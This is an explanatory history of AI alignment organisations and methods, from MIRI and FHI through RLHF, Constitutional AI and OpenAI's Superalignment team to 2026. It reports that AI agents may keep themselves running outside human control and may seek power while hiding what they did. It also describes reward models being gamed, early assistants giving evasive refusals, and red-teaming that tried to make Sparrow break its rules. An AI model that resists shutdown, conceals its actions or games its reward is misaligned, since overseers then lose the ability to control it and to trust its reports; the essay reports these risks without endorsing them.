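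Two of these five joined companies, but only Leike's was a frontier AI company. Ord stayed at Oxford, Sandberg joined another research centre, and Ough doesn't name an employer for Drexler. None of the five went into government, though several of FHI's junior researchers had been seconded there.

Leike and Armstrong were also the two who had worked mainly on alignment, which is consistent with companies mostly wanting people with technical skills. But two people are far too few to establish that, and Leike left in 2016, before FHI's largest grants. The junior researchers who left after 2020 would be much better evidence, because they had their careers ahead of them and companies were hiring.

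Competition from companies probably worsened FHI's loss of staff. FHI had to follow Oxford's pay scales even when it had millions of pounds it couldn't spend, and a researcher on a short contract with little chance of renewal had good reason to take a better-paid job elsewhere. But FHI's largest team left to become a nonprofit, and FHI would have lost most of its other staff even without this competition. Companies probably influenced where FHI's researchers went more than whether they left.

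### MIRI keeps its research private

While FHI was expanding, MIRI withdrew from public view. *2018 Update* (Nate Soares, 2018) announced in November 2018 that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most new results to itself unless someone deliberately decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

Soares worried that MIRI's work might help people build more capable AI. The institute was aiming for "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It is hard to know in advance what a clearer idea will be useful for.

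Soares gave two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper limit for each number, which ensures that rounding errors never become larger than the user assumes. It doesn't make the computer any faster, so publishing it would be safe. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can recognise a picture of a cat, though it can't be used to do this on its own. Soares didn't know which example a successful theory of alignment would resemble.

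MIRI also had practical reasons for keeping its research private. Some of its researchers had noticed that they avoided certain ideas because they didn't yet know whether these would be safe to publish. They thought more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from unfinished work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, whose observations of electricity and magnetism filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

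Soares wrote that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism, work with people elsewhere and persuade donors that its work was worth funding. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because it had more money than before and because, since the Puerto Rico conference, other people had taken on much of the job of persuading scientists to care about AI risk. He believed that most work motivated by AI safety was really an attempt to influence the field, and he wanted MIRI to take "a straight shot" at alignment. He named Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as someone else who was doing this.

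Soares's main argument for secrecy was weaker if AGI was close, because developers would then build it with existing deep learning methods, leaving little time for MIRI's ideas to make AI more capable. Soares recognised this, but his colleagues disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. AI has since advanced very quickly through deep learning, so the secrecy probably prevented less harm than he thought it might.

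Keeping research private certainly made MIRI less visible. Anyone entering the field in 2019 could read about the backflip experiment or about debate, but not about the research MIRI considered its most important. Outsiders had to judge that research mainly by MIRI's own descriptions.

MIRI kept growing at first despite the policy. Its *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell, and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

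### The 2020 reassessment

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the effort to find an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make this research their main work, partly because it was going slowly and they thought the field had a deadline.

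Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because MIRI published so little of the work. Soares and some of his colleagues still thought the theory might be sound, and part of the team kept trying to rescue it.

MIRI lost its central place despite having enough money for its research. It spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, about seven times its 2015 budget, including some on moving staff to rural areas during the pandemic. That year it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other donors, and it decided not to hold a winter fundraiser because it had no firm plans to present. Its budget was too small to train a large language model, but its researchers were looking for an alternative to such systems.

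Some of MIRI's staff left for what MIRI called "different work" because the institute was moving away from the research they were best suited to. MIRI's stated reason didn't involve better offers elsewhere, but it didn't name the staff or say where they were going, so its update doesn't show how many joined companies. The failure of the new research removed much of the reason to stay for engineers and researchers who had joined MIRI to work on it.

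MIRI's smaller public projects continued. Scott Garrabrant worked on Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Evan Hubinger worked closer to the companies' research, spending much of the year on their proposals for supervising powerful AI. Armstrong, still affiliated with both institutes, wrote a paper with Leike and two others at DeepMind on how an agent might manipulate the process by which it learns its goals.

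After MIRI's main project failed, its leaders were no more hopeful about the companies' approach than before. They remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and said their next project was unlikely to resemble anything popular elsewhere. They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for new ideas, supporting their existing research on a smaller scale and explaining their views in public. Their agent foundations team stayed the same size, and they didn't try to expand it. They also helped set up a shared office for other organisations, including Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, and often encouraged people who didn't fit MIRI's unusual requirements to apply there.

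### From research to campaigning

In 2023 MIRI turned to politics. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive that autumn, explained the change in a strategy update in January 2024. MIRI now wanted the world's major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until they understood how to control it. Public communication would support that aim. Research would continue, but probably with a lower priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, called public communication and policy change the institute's new top priority.

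Bourgon gave two main reasons. First, MIRI's leaders had become even less confident that anyone would solve alignment in time, and OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Second, the public had taken their warnings more seriously than they had thought possible. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week in March 2023. That year the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon spoke at a US Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked everyone present how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

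MIRI thought its new plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely to work than any other plan it knew of. Besides doubting their own research, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that nobody should attempt technical alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence, and that people should first find ways to make themselves smarter.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change. In a note to the update, she wrote that research was still what MIRI did best, at least beyond the next few years. She wanted it to hire more people for experimental work and to help write safety standards. She also thought MIRI would achieve more by persuading regulators and company leaders with technical arguments than by addressing the general public.

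A reader of the update objected that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a reasonable point about the problem, but it doesn't show that the next good idea would arrive in time, which was MIRI's worry.

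MIRI (2025) later described technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. Bourgon's account is more accurate because it also covers MIRI's early attempt to speed up AI and the years from about 2006 to 2012, when it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk. MIRI had changed its mission several times before it did so again in 2023, but by then far more people were working on alignment elsewhere, so the field depended on it much less.

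In its updates, MIRI describes a research programme that failed by its own standards and leaders who lost faith in the alternatives. It doesn't blame companies for hiring away its staff, although it seldom says where people went. The companies affected MIRI most visibly through their products, which convinced it that time was short and gave it a much larger audience.

MIRI drew on that audience for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It became an instant bestseller in September 2025, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026). Two months later, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. MIRI's fundraiser that winter, its first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million of a $6 million target, but *Announcing major new donations, and recapping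 the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported large gifts the following June.

In 2026 MIRI publishes daily news and commentary about AI, by its own writers and analysts, through a service called AI StopWatch. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes people who come for those subjects will listen to its longer-term warnings. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) also lists six papers on technical AI governance for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and a newspaper article urging the US government to lead a global halt.

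In 2015, MIRI's researchers were trying to design an agent that would not interfere with its own off switch. In a 2026 memo, MIRI warned that people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI, because AI agents will probably learn to keep themselves running outside human control.

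## 2020 to 2023: language models, Anthropic and Superalignment

In September 2019, two months after Microsoft's investment, OpenAI researchers applied the method from the backflip experiment to GPT-2, a language model. Language models learn to predict text that people have written, so they imitate bad writing as readily as good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers trained GPT-2 to write text that people preferred.

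They paid labelers to pick the best of four samples of GPT-2's writing. After 5,000 choices, the model could continue a passage in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and labelers preferred the results to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Training it to summarize used 60,000 choices and worked less well. The model learned to copy whole sentences, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new.

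Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and found 29 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. But the labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, probably because copied sentences were quick to check. The researchers thought the human summaries were better.

A bug reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people liked least, in fluent English. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

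### Why alignment researchers wanted larger models

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes machines talking to people as "key to extracting information about human values". Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers, explained why in a 2022 interview, Filan's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had been studying safety methods through thought experiments and small mathematical models. But methods such as debate require people and machines to discuss problems in words. Their success would depend on real people and real language models, so the researchers needed to test them with both.

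Irving also had a practical argument for working on language. He thought that aligning an AI system for any task would require language as well as the task itself, so if the task was also language, researchers had one thing to work on instead of two.

That argument supports using language models, but not necessarily building enormous ones. The case for larger models arose because the early ones could do so little. In a passage from *The Infinity Machine* quoted in *What just happened?*, Irving recalls that the researchers struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei, who led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, argued that larger models would help alignment research. Christiano had done more than almost anyone to persuade alignment researchers to work with existing methods, but *What just happened?* reports that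 within OpenAI he opposed the plan to build larger models, which Irving supported.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, compared with 774 million in the version of GPT-2 used in the 2019 experiments. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, equivalent to almost ten years of work by a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second. Amodei's team had 10,000 Nvidia V100 graphics chips.

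If each chip managed 30 trillion useful operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour to rent, the training run would take about 2.9 million chip-hours and cost roughly $4.4 million. MIRI spent $7.4 million in total in 2020, so one such run would have used up more than half its budget, not counting engineers' pay or the smaller models that researchers normally train first. In 2017, the compute for an Atari experiment with human feedback had cost about $25.

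FHI probably had enough unspent grant money for a training run like this, but it would have needed a team of engineers as well as the chips, and Oxford had stopped it from hiring.

### Irving moves to DeepMind

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. He had previously worked at Google Brain. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists no position at MIRI or FHI.

DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's language models. Demis Hassabis doubted that a system could get very far with words alone, without any experience of the world they describe. Irving replied that people do have that experience and have put a great deal of it into language. According to Mallaby, he reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", for his new colleagues. He also knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, though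 he wasn't free to say so.

In 2020 Irving, an alignment researcher, and his colleague Jack Rae began work on Gopher, the first large language model at DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival. Irving helped to start DeepMind's language model programme partly so that he could do alignment research on the resulting model.

Irving still hoped to make debate work. A debate has to end in facts that the judge can check, and few useful facts are known to everybody. His team therefore trained a version of Gopher, called GopherCite, to support its answers with quotations from sources. He had learned from the work on summaries that even a simple task can require outside information. For example, a good summary may explain a technical term or convert a sum of money into another currency, using information that the article may not contain.

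In another project, researchers used one language model to try to make a second one misbehave. The first model wrote about a million questions, and a program checked the second model's answers for problems such as offensive language. The program made mistakes, but it could narrow a million answers down to a number people had time to read.

When Filan asked whether this kind of research also made AI more capable, Irving mostly agreed. A method that lets a small amount of human feedback guide a powerful model also gets more useful work out of that model. Irving accepted that he might be speeding up AGI's arrival, but he didn't see how anyone could solve the whole problem without such methods.

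### The departures from OpenAI

Amodei and his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, also left and founded Anthropic. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

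In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million. This was four times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and about 17 times what MIRI had spent in 2020. Anthropic said it would use the money for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. The announcement listed the team's earlier work, including GPT-3, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the research on learning from human preferences.

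Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to MIRI, led this funding round for Anthropic. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder. Anthropic's founders came from another company, but some of its investors had previously supported the independent institutes.

The founders and their colleagues gave their scientific reasons in Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They argued that researchers should study a problem directly unless they have a good reason not to. Alignment researchers used to have such a reason, because there were no capable, general-purpose AI systems to study. They had worked instead on theory, on very specialised systems or on one technique at a time. Askell and colleagues thought that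 large language models had now made direct study possible.

They also considered the objection that aligning a much more capable AI would be a different kind of problem. If they could align current models, they would have a starting point for studying how the problem changes as models improve. If they kept failing, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for more alignment research and more caution in building larger models. Either result would make the research worthwhile, provided the failures appeared in models too weak to do serious damage and companies then became more cautious.

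None of this explains why the founders needed a new company, since OpenAI already had large models and an alignment team. *What just happened?* says that Anthropic's staff give varied reasons for their work, from promoting alignment to beating OpenAI or China.

Christiano also left OpenAI, but he set up a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, to do more theoretical work. One problem he wrote about was "eliciting latent knowledge". An AI may have read far more than the people supervising it, and its answer may depend on things they don't know. Christiano asked how they could get it to tell them what it knows, rather than what merely sounds right to them.

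Irving thought that work on this problem and his own research were both necessary. He mostly assumed that a model would try to explain itself, and looked for ways to make the explanation short enough for a person to check. Christiano was working on how to get an honest explanation, and could make progress without training a model the size of GPT-3.

The 2019 GPT-2 paper had eight authors, at least four of whom had left OpenAI by the end of 2021. Amodei and Tom Brown were at Anthropic, Irving was at DeepMind and Christiano was at his nonprofit. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. He had come to DeepMind from FHI, but most moves in these years were between companies.

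Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led Anthropic's second funding round. By then, Anthropic had around 40 people, about as many as FHI had employed at its largest.

### A helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Askell and colleagues called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant does what the user asks and requests more information when it needs it. An honest one gives accurate information, doesn't express more confidence than it should and doesn't claim abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight. A harmless one avoids offending people and politely refuses to help with something dangerous, like building a bomb.

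These aims conflict when a user wants to do harm, so the definition goes beyond doing what the user intends. Askell and colleagues made whoever deploys the AI, in practice usually a company, responsible for deciding what counts as harm.

In their simplest experiment, they left the model unchanged and wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They put these conversations in front of the user's question. A language model continues text in the style of what came before, so the model answered more like the imaginary assistant. They tried this on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

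The results were some of the best evidence for studying large models. The imaginary conversations lowered small models' scores on programming tests, apparently by confusing them, but raised the scores of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The conversations also made models less likely to continue an offensive passage offensively, and this effect was much stronger in the larger models. Someone who could afford only the small models would have concluded that making an assistant better behaved also made it less capable.

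The advantage of the largest model was less clear. Contractors who talked with the assistants barely preferred the model with 52 billion parameters to the one with 13 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the contractors' simple instructions and incentive to finish quickly. That may be right, but it also means the researchers had trouble measuring whether their largest model was any better.

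They also compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to tell better answers from worse ones. The second approach worked much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with a summary. It made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. A model needed fewer human judgements if it was first trained on public data, such as the votes on answers at the website Stack Exchange.

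*What just happened?* objects that Anthropic was inventing a general-purpose assistant, partly to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer, and that a more helpful assistant is also a more capable product.

### InstructGPT

Leike and Ryan Lowe led OpenAI's next big alignment project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. By the time the paper came out, two of its coauthors had left OpenAI, Amanda Askell for Anthropic and Christiano for the Alignment Research Center.

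OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and trained the model in three stages.

1. Labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written themselves. GPT-3 learned to imitate the responses.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, the model produced several responses and labelers ranked them. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, much as in the 2017 experiments.
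3. The language model from the first stage wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so the researchers got far more information from each labeler than if they had shown two responses at a time.

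The third stage has the same weakness as the experiments with Pong, because a model can find strange responses that the reward model likes and people don't. Ouyang and colleagues therefore penalised the model for moving too far from the one they had at the end of the first stage. Leaving out some details, the score for a response was

reward − β × log(P_new / P_old),

where P_new is the probability that the model being trained gives that response, P_old is the probability that the first-stage model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reward is 2 and β is 0.1. If training has made the response ten times as likely, the score falls to about 1.77. If training has made it a thousand times as likely, the score falls to 1.31. The model can still change its behaviour, but a large change has to earn a large reward.

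Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt began with examples to help it follow instructions.

The small model was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, but this doesn't mean that it knew more. In one example, somebody asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with more requests for stories, which is a plausible way for a document containing such a request to continue, while the large InstructGPT model writes about the frog.

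Labelers who had taken no part in the training had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't just learned the tastes of 40 particular people. In tasks such as summarising a text, it added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Researchers at institutes could still contribute tests to this kind of work, even if they couldn't build the models. Owain Evans at FHI had helped to create TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

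InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it usually followed harmful instructions. If a user asked it to be offensive, it was much more offensive than GPT-3. It also tended to accept false assumptions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts".

Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say whose preferences the model had learned, and they didn't claim that these were the right people to decide how an AI should behave. The labelers mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts.

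The first and third stages of the alignment training took about 65 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, less than 2% of the compute for GPT-3 itself. On the same assumptions about chips and rent as before, that comes to around $78,000, plus the cost of the labelers. MIRI or FHI could have afforded it, but they didn't have a copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI's customers used through an online service. Researchers at an institute could send the model questions, but they couldn't retrain it as Ouyang and colleagues did.

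OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It used techniques from InstructGPT and, according to *What just happened?*, much of the code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several researchers had joined WebGPT because they cared about alignment and thought a model able to look things up would be more honest.

### Written rules and AI judges

Asking people which response they prefer reveals little about why they prefer it. DeepMind tried to get more specific information with its chatbot Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Irving was the paper's last author, and Hassabis was a co-author.

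People gave Sparrow two kinds of feedback. They chose the best of several responses, as with InstructGPT, and they tried to trick it into breaking one particular rule, then reported whether it had. The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the choices and another on the reports, and used both in reinforcement learning. Sparrow could also search Google, and it displayed the passage it found beside its answer so that people could check the answer.

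When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, people judged the answer plausible and the evidence sufficient 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. The training didn't help with some rules, including those against insults, stereotypes and medical advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules because they worried about the effect on the people doing the work. Sparrow also sometimes found websites that supported a bad answer.

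The rules were meant to test the method, and Glaese and colleagues said they would need a lot of expansion before anyone relied on them. The paper also includes Irving's longer-term plan, in which later systems might argue for and against their own answers to help people judge those answers.

Hassabis later said he had expected Sparrow to fail because reinforcement learning "seemed too easy". According to *What just happened?*, Sparrow was important for developing Gemini, Google's later family of models.

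Anthropic replaced some of the human judges with a language model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) relied on short lists of principles, called a constitution, instead of human judgements about which responses were harmful.

Bai and colleagues started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, and gave it requests designed to produce harmful answers. One request was for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers' program then prompted the model to explain what was wrong with its answer, and the model wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The program then prompted it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea. The researchers did this four times for each of about 183,000 requests, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time.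 They then trained a model on the rewritten answers.

Next, this model wrote two answers to each request, and another language model applied the principles to choose the less harmful one. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

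Human testers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also almost never dodged difficult questions. Anthropic's earlier assistant had often said it couldn't answer, because the people who trained it had rewarded evasive replies.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older assistant. Bai and colleagues told the testers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, but the older assistant's training data came from labelers who had no such instruction. Some of the new assistant's advantage probably came from the new instruction rather than from replacing people with an AI.

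The AI's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally better. For large models, leaving out the criticism made little difference. With too much training, the assistant began to scold users, or to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests.

A list of principles is easier to read than tens of thousands of individual judgements, so outsiders can at least see what the developer was aiming for. But Anthropic's researchers had chosen these principles themselves, in a way they admitted was fairly ad hoc. They also warned that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see. If the AI judge misapplies a principle, it will repeat the mistake throughout the training data.

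Companies have since developed all these methods much further, so the error rates from 2022 are a poor guide to current assistants. Constitutional AI was also an early, practical way to have AI help people supervise AI, an idea that Christiano, Irving and Leike had shared since 2018.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made that idea its main plan for aligning machines much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve the main technical problems in four years. It said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. It acknowledged that methods like the one behind InstructGPT would not be enough, because they depend on people being able to judge what the AI does.

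The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and run it on a very large amount of compute. To train this automated researcher, they would use AI systems to help evaluate its work, and study how it behaved on tasks that people couldn't check. They would also search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of problems inside the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the misalignment.

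The plan needs an AI that can make progress on alignment but is not yet dangerous, and it needs people to be able to recognise good alignment research. The blogger Zvi welcomed the resources and OpenAI's willingness to change its approach in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, but he couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the team. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet and had spent most of his career making AI more capable. OpenAI said alignment was now his main research focus.

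OpenAI promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, it would be only 2% of the new total. It was still far more than any institute could have offered, but Fortune (2024) later reported that OpenAI never kept the promise.

The Superalignment team's first members came from OpenAI's existing alignment team and other parts of the company. OpenAI also wanted to recruit excellent machine learning researchers and engineers, including people who had never worked on alignment. It told them that aligning a superintelligence was "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and that this was the time to switch to alignment.

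## 2024 to 2026: departures from company teams and the argument over the result

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after presenting it as a four-year project. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other parts of the company.

### The dispute over Superalignment's compute

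For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people who knew the team's work. All six said the team never received anything close to the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised. It had an ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

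The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether 20% over four years meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That is well short of 5% a year, but it doesn't rule out a plan to provide most of the compute at the end. OpenAI closed the team before it was a year old, so nobody can know whether the company would have provided the rest later.

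The team had also lost Sutskever, its most powerful member. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who was on the board, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part, and Altman got his job back. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after this, and they thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to get it more. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

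These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. But Leike said much the same under his own name. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that Leike also urged the colleagues he was leaving to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

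The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper in which it used a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The team never received the compute it needed to pursue its more ambitious ideas.

Even 1% of OpenAI's compute was probably more than MIRI or FHI could have bought. But alignment researchers at a company can use its compute only if their managers agree, and those managers also have products to launch. Researchers at an institute have much less compute, but they don't have to compete with product teams for it.

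OpenAI said the change would integrate the team's work more closely with the rest of its research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their companies and gave similar reasons. Critics replied that a separate team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and give it influence over decisions. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic to OpenAI but thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical.

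Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model can see its problems sooner and fix them more easily. This helps most with existing models. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". But the Superalignment team's job was to prepare for machines that nobody had built yet and that therefore could not be tested.

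Leike's public criticism was unusual partly because of OpenAI's exit agreements. People who left had to promise not to criticise the company or even mention the promise, and they could lose shares they had already earned if they broke it or refused to sign. Former employees' silence was therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision on shares, was embarrassed by it and would have it changed, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Paul Christiano has acknowledged signing the standard agreement, though he disputes one critic's analysis of it.

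### Moves to other companies and into government

At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the months before Kahn's article. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

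| Person | Left OpenAI | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Spring 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a new AI company |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Richard Ngo | Late 2024 | Independent research |

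Four of these six went to other AI companies. Thinking Machines Lab is a startup that Murati founded after she also left OpenAI. The table covers only well-known people, and more junior researchers who left may have chosen differently.

Leike had now worked at FHI and all three main frontier companies. Ngo left OpenAI mostly because it had dissolved his team, which Miles Brundage led. Ngo has said he could have stayed, but with much less freedom to choose his research.

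DeepMind's alignment research was growing at the same time. Its main team working on existential risk had struggled in 2018 to recruit anyone with a conventional machine learning background. The team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in part of 2024, making it about 90% larger overall. Google DeepMind describes an alignment group with subteams for scalable oversight and for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A second group works on the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

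Some leading researchers moved to government, an option that barely existed before 2023. Christiano left his nonprofit's research to join the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he evaluated new models. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for Britain's equivalent. Irving said that technical safety work inside companies makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the benefits often outweighed the risks, but he found the arguments for this "uneasy to live in day to day".

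Government researchers can examine the companies' models and have no product to sell. But they depend on the companies for access and on politicians for funding, so they are not independent in the way MIRI was.

In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI, joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He remains an adviser at CAISI but takes no part there in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI.

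In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He stressed that these were subjective guesses, not model results. His main worry was that AI systems might soon do AI research without people. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and within six months the field might make more algorithmic progress than it had in nearly a decade.

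He also thought that training agents to maximize reward might lead them to seek power and hide what they had done. He wrote that recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

Christiano didn't think that OpenAI, or the industry, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify. Holden Karnofsky had joined the same board in 2017 for similar reasons. A board member has more formal power than a researcher, but the events of November 2023 showed that even a board's decision to fire the chief executive may not last if the staff won't accept it.

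The day before OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

### Ngo's case against the alignment teams

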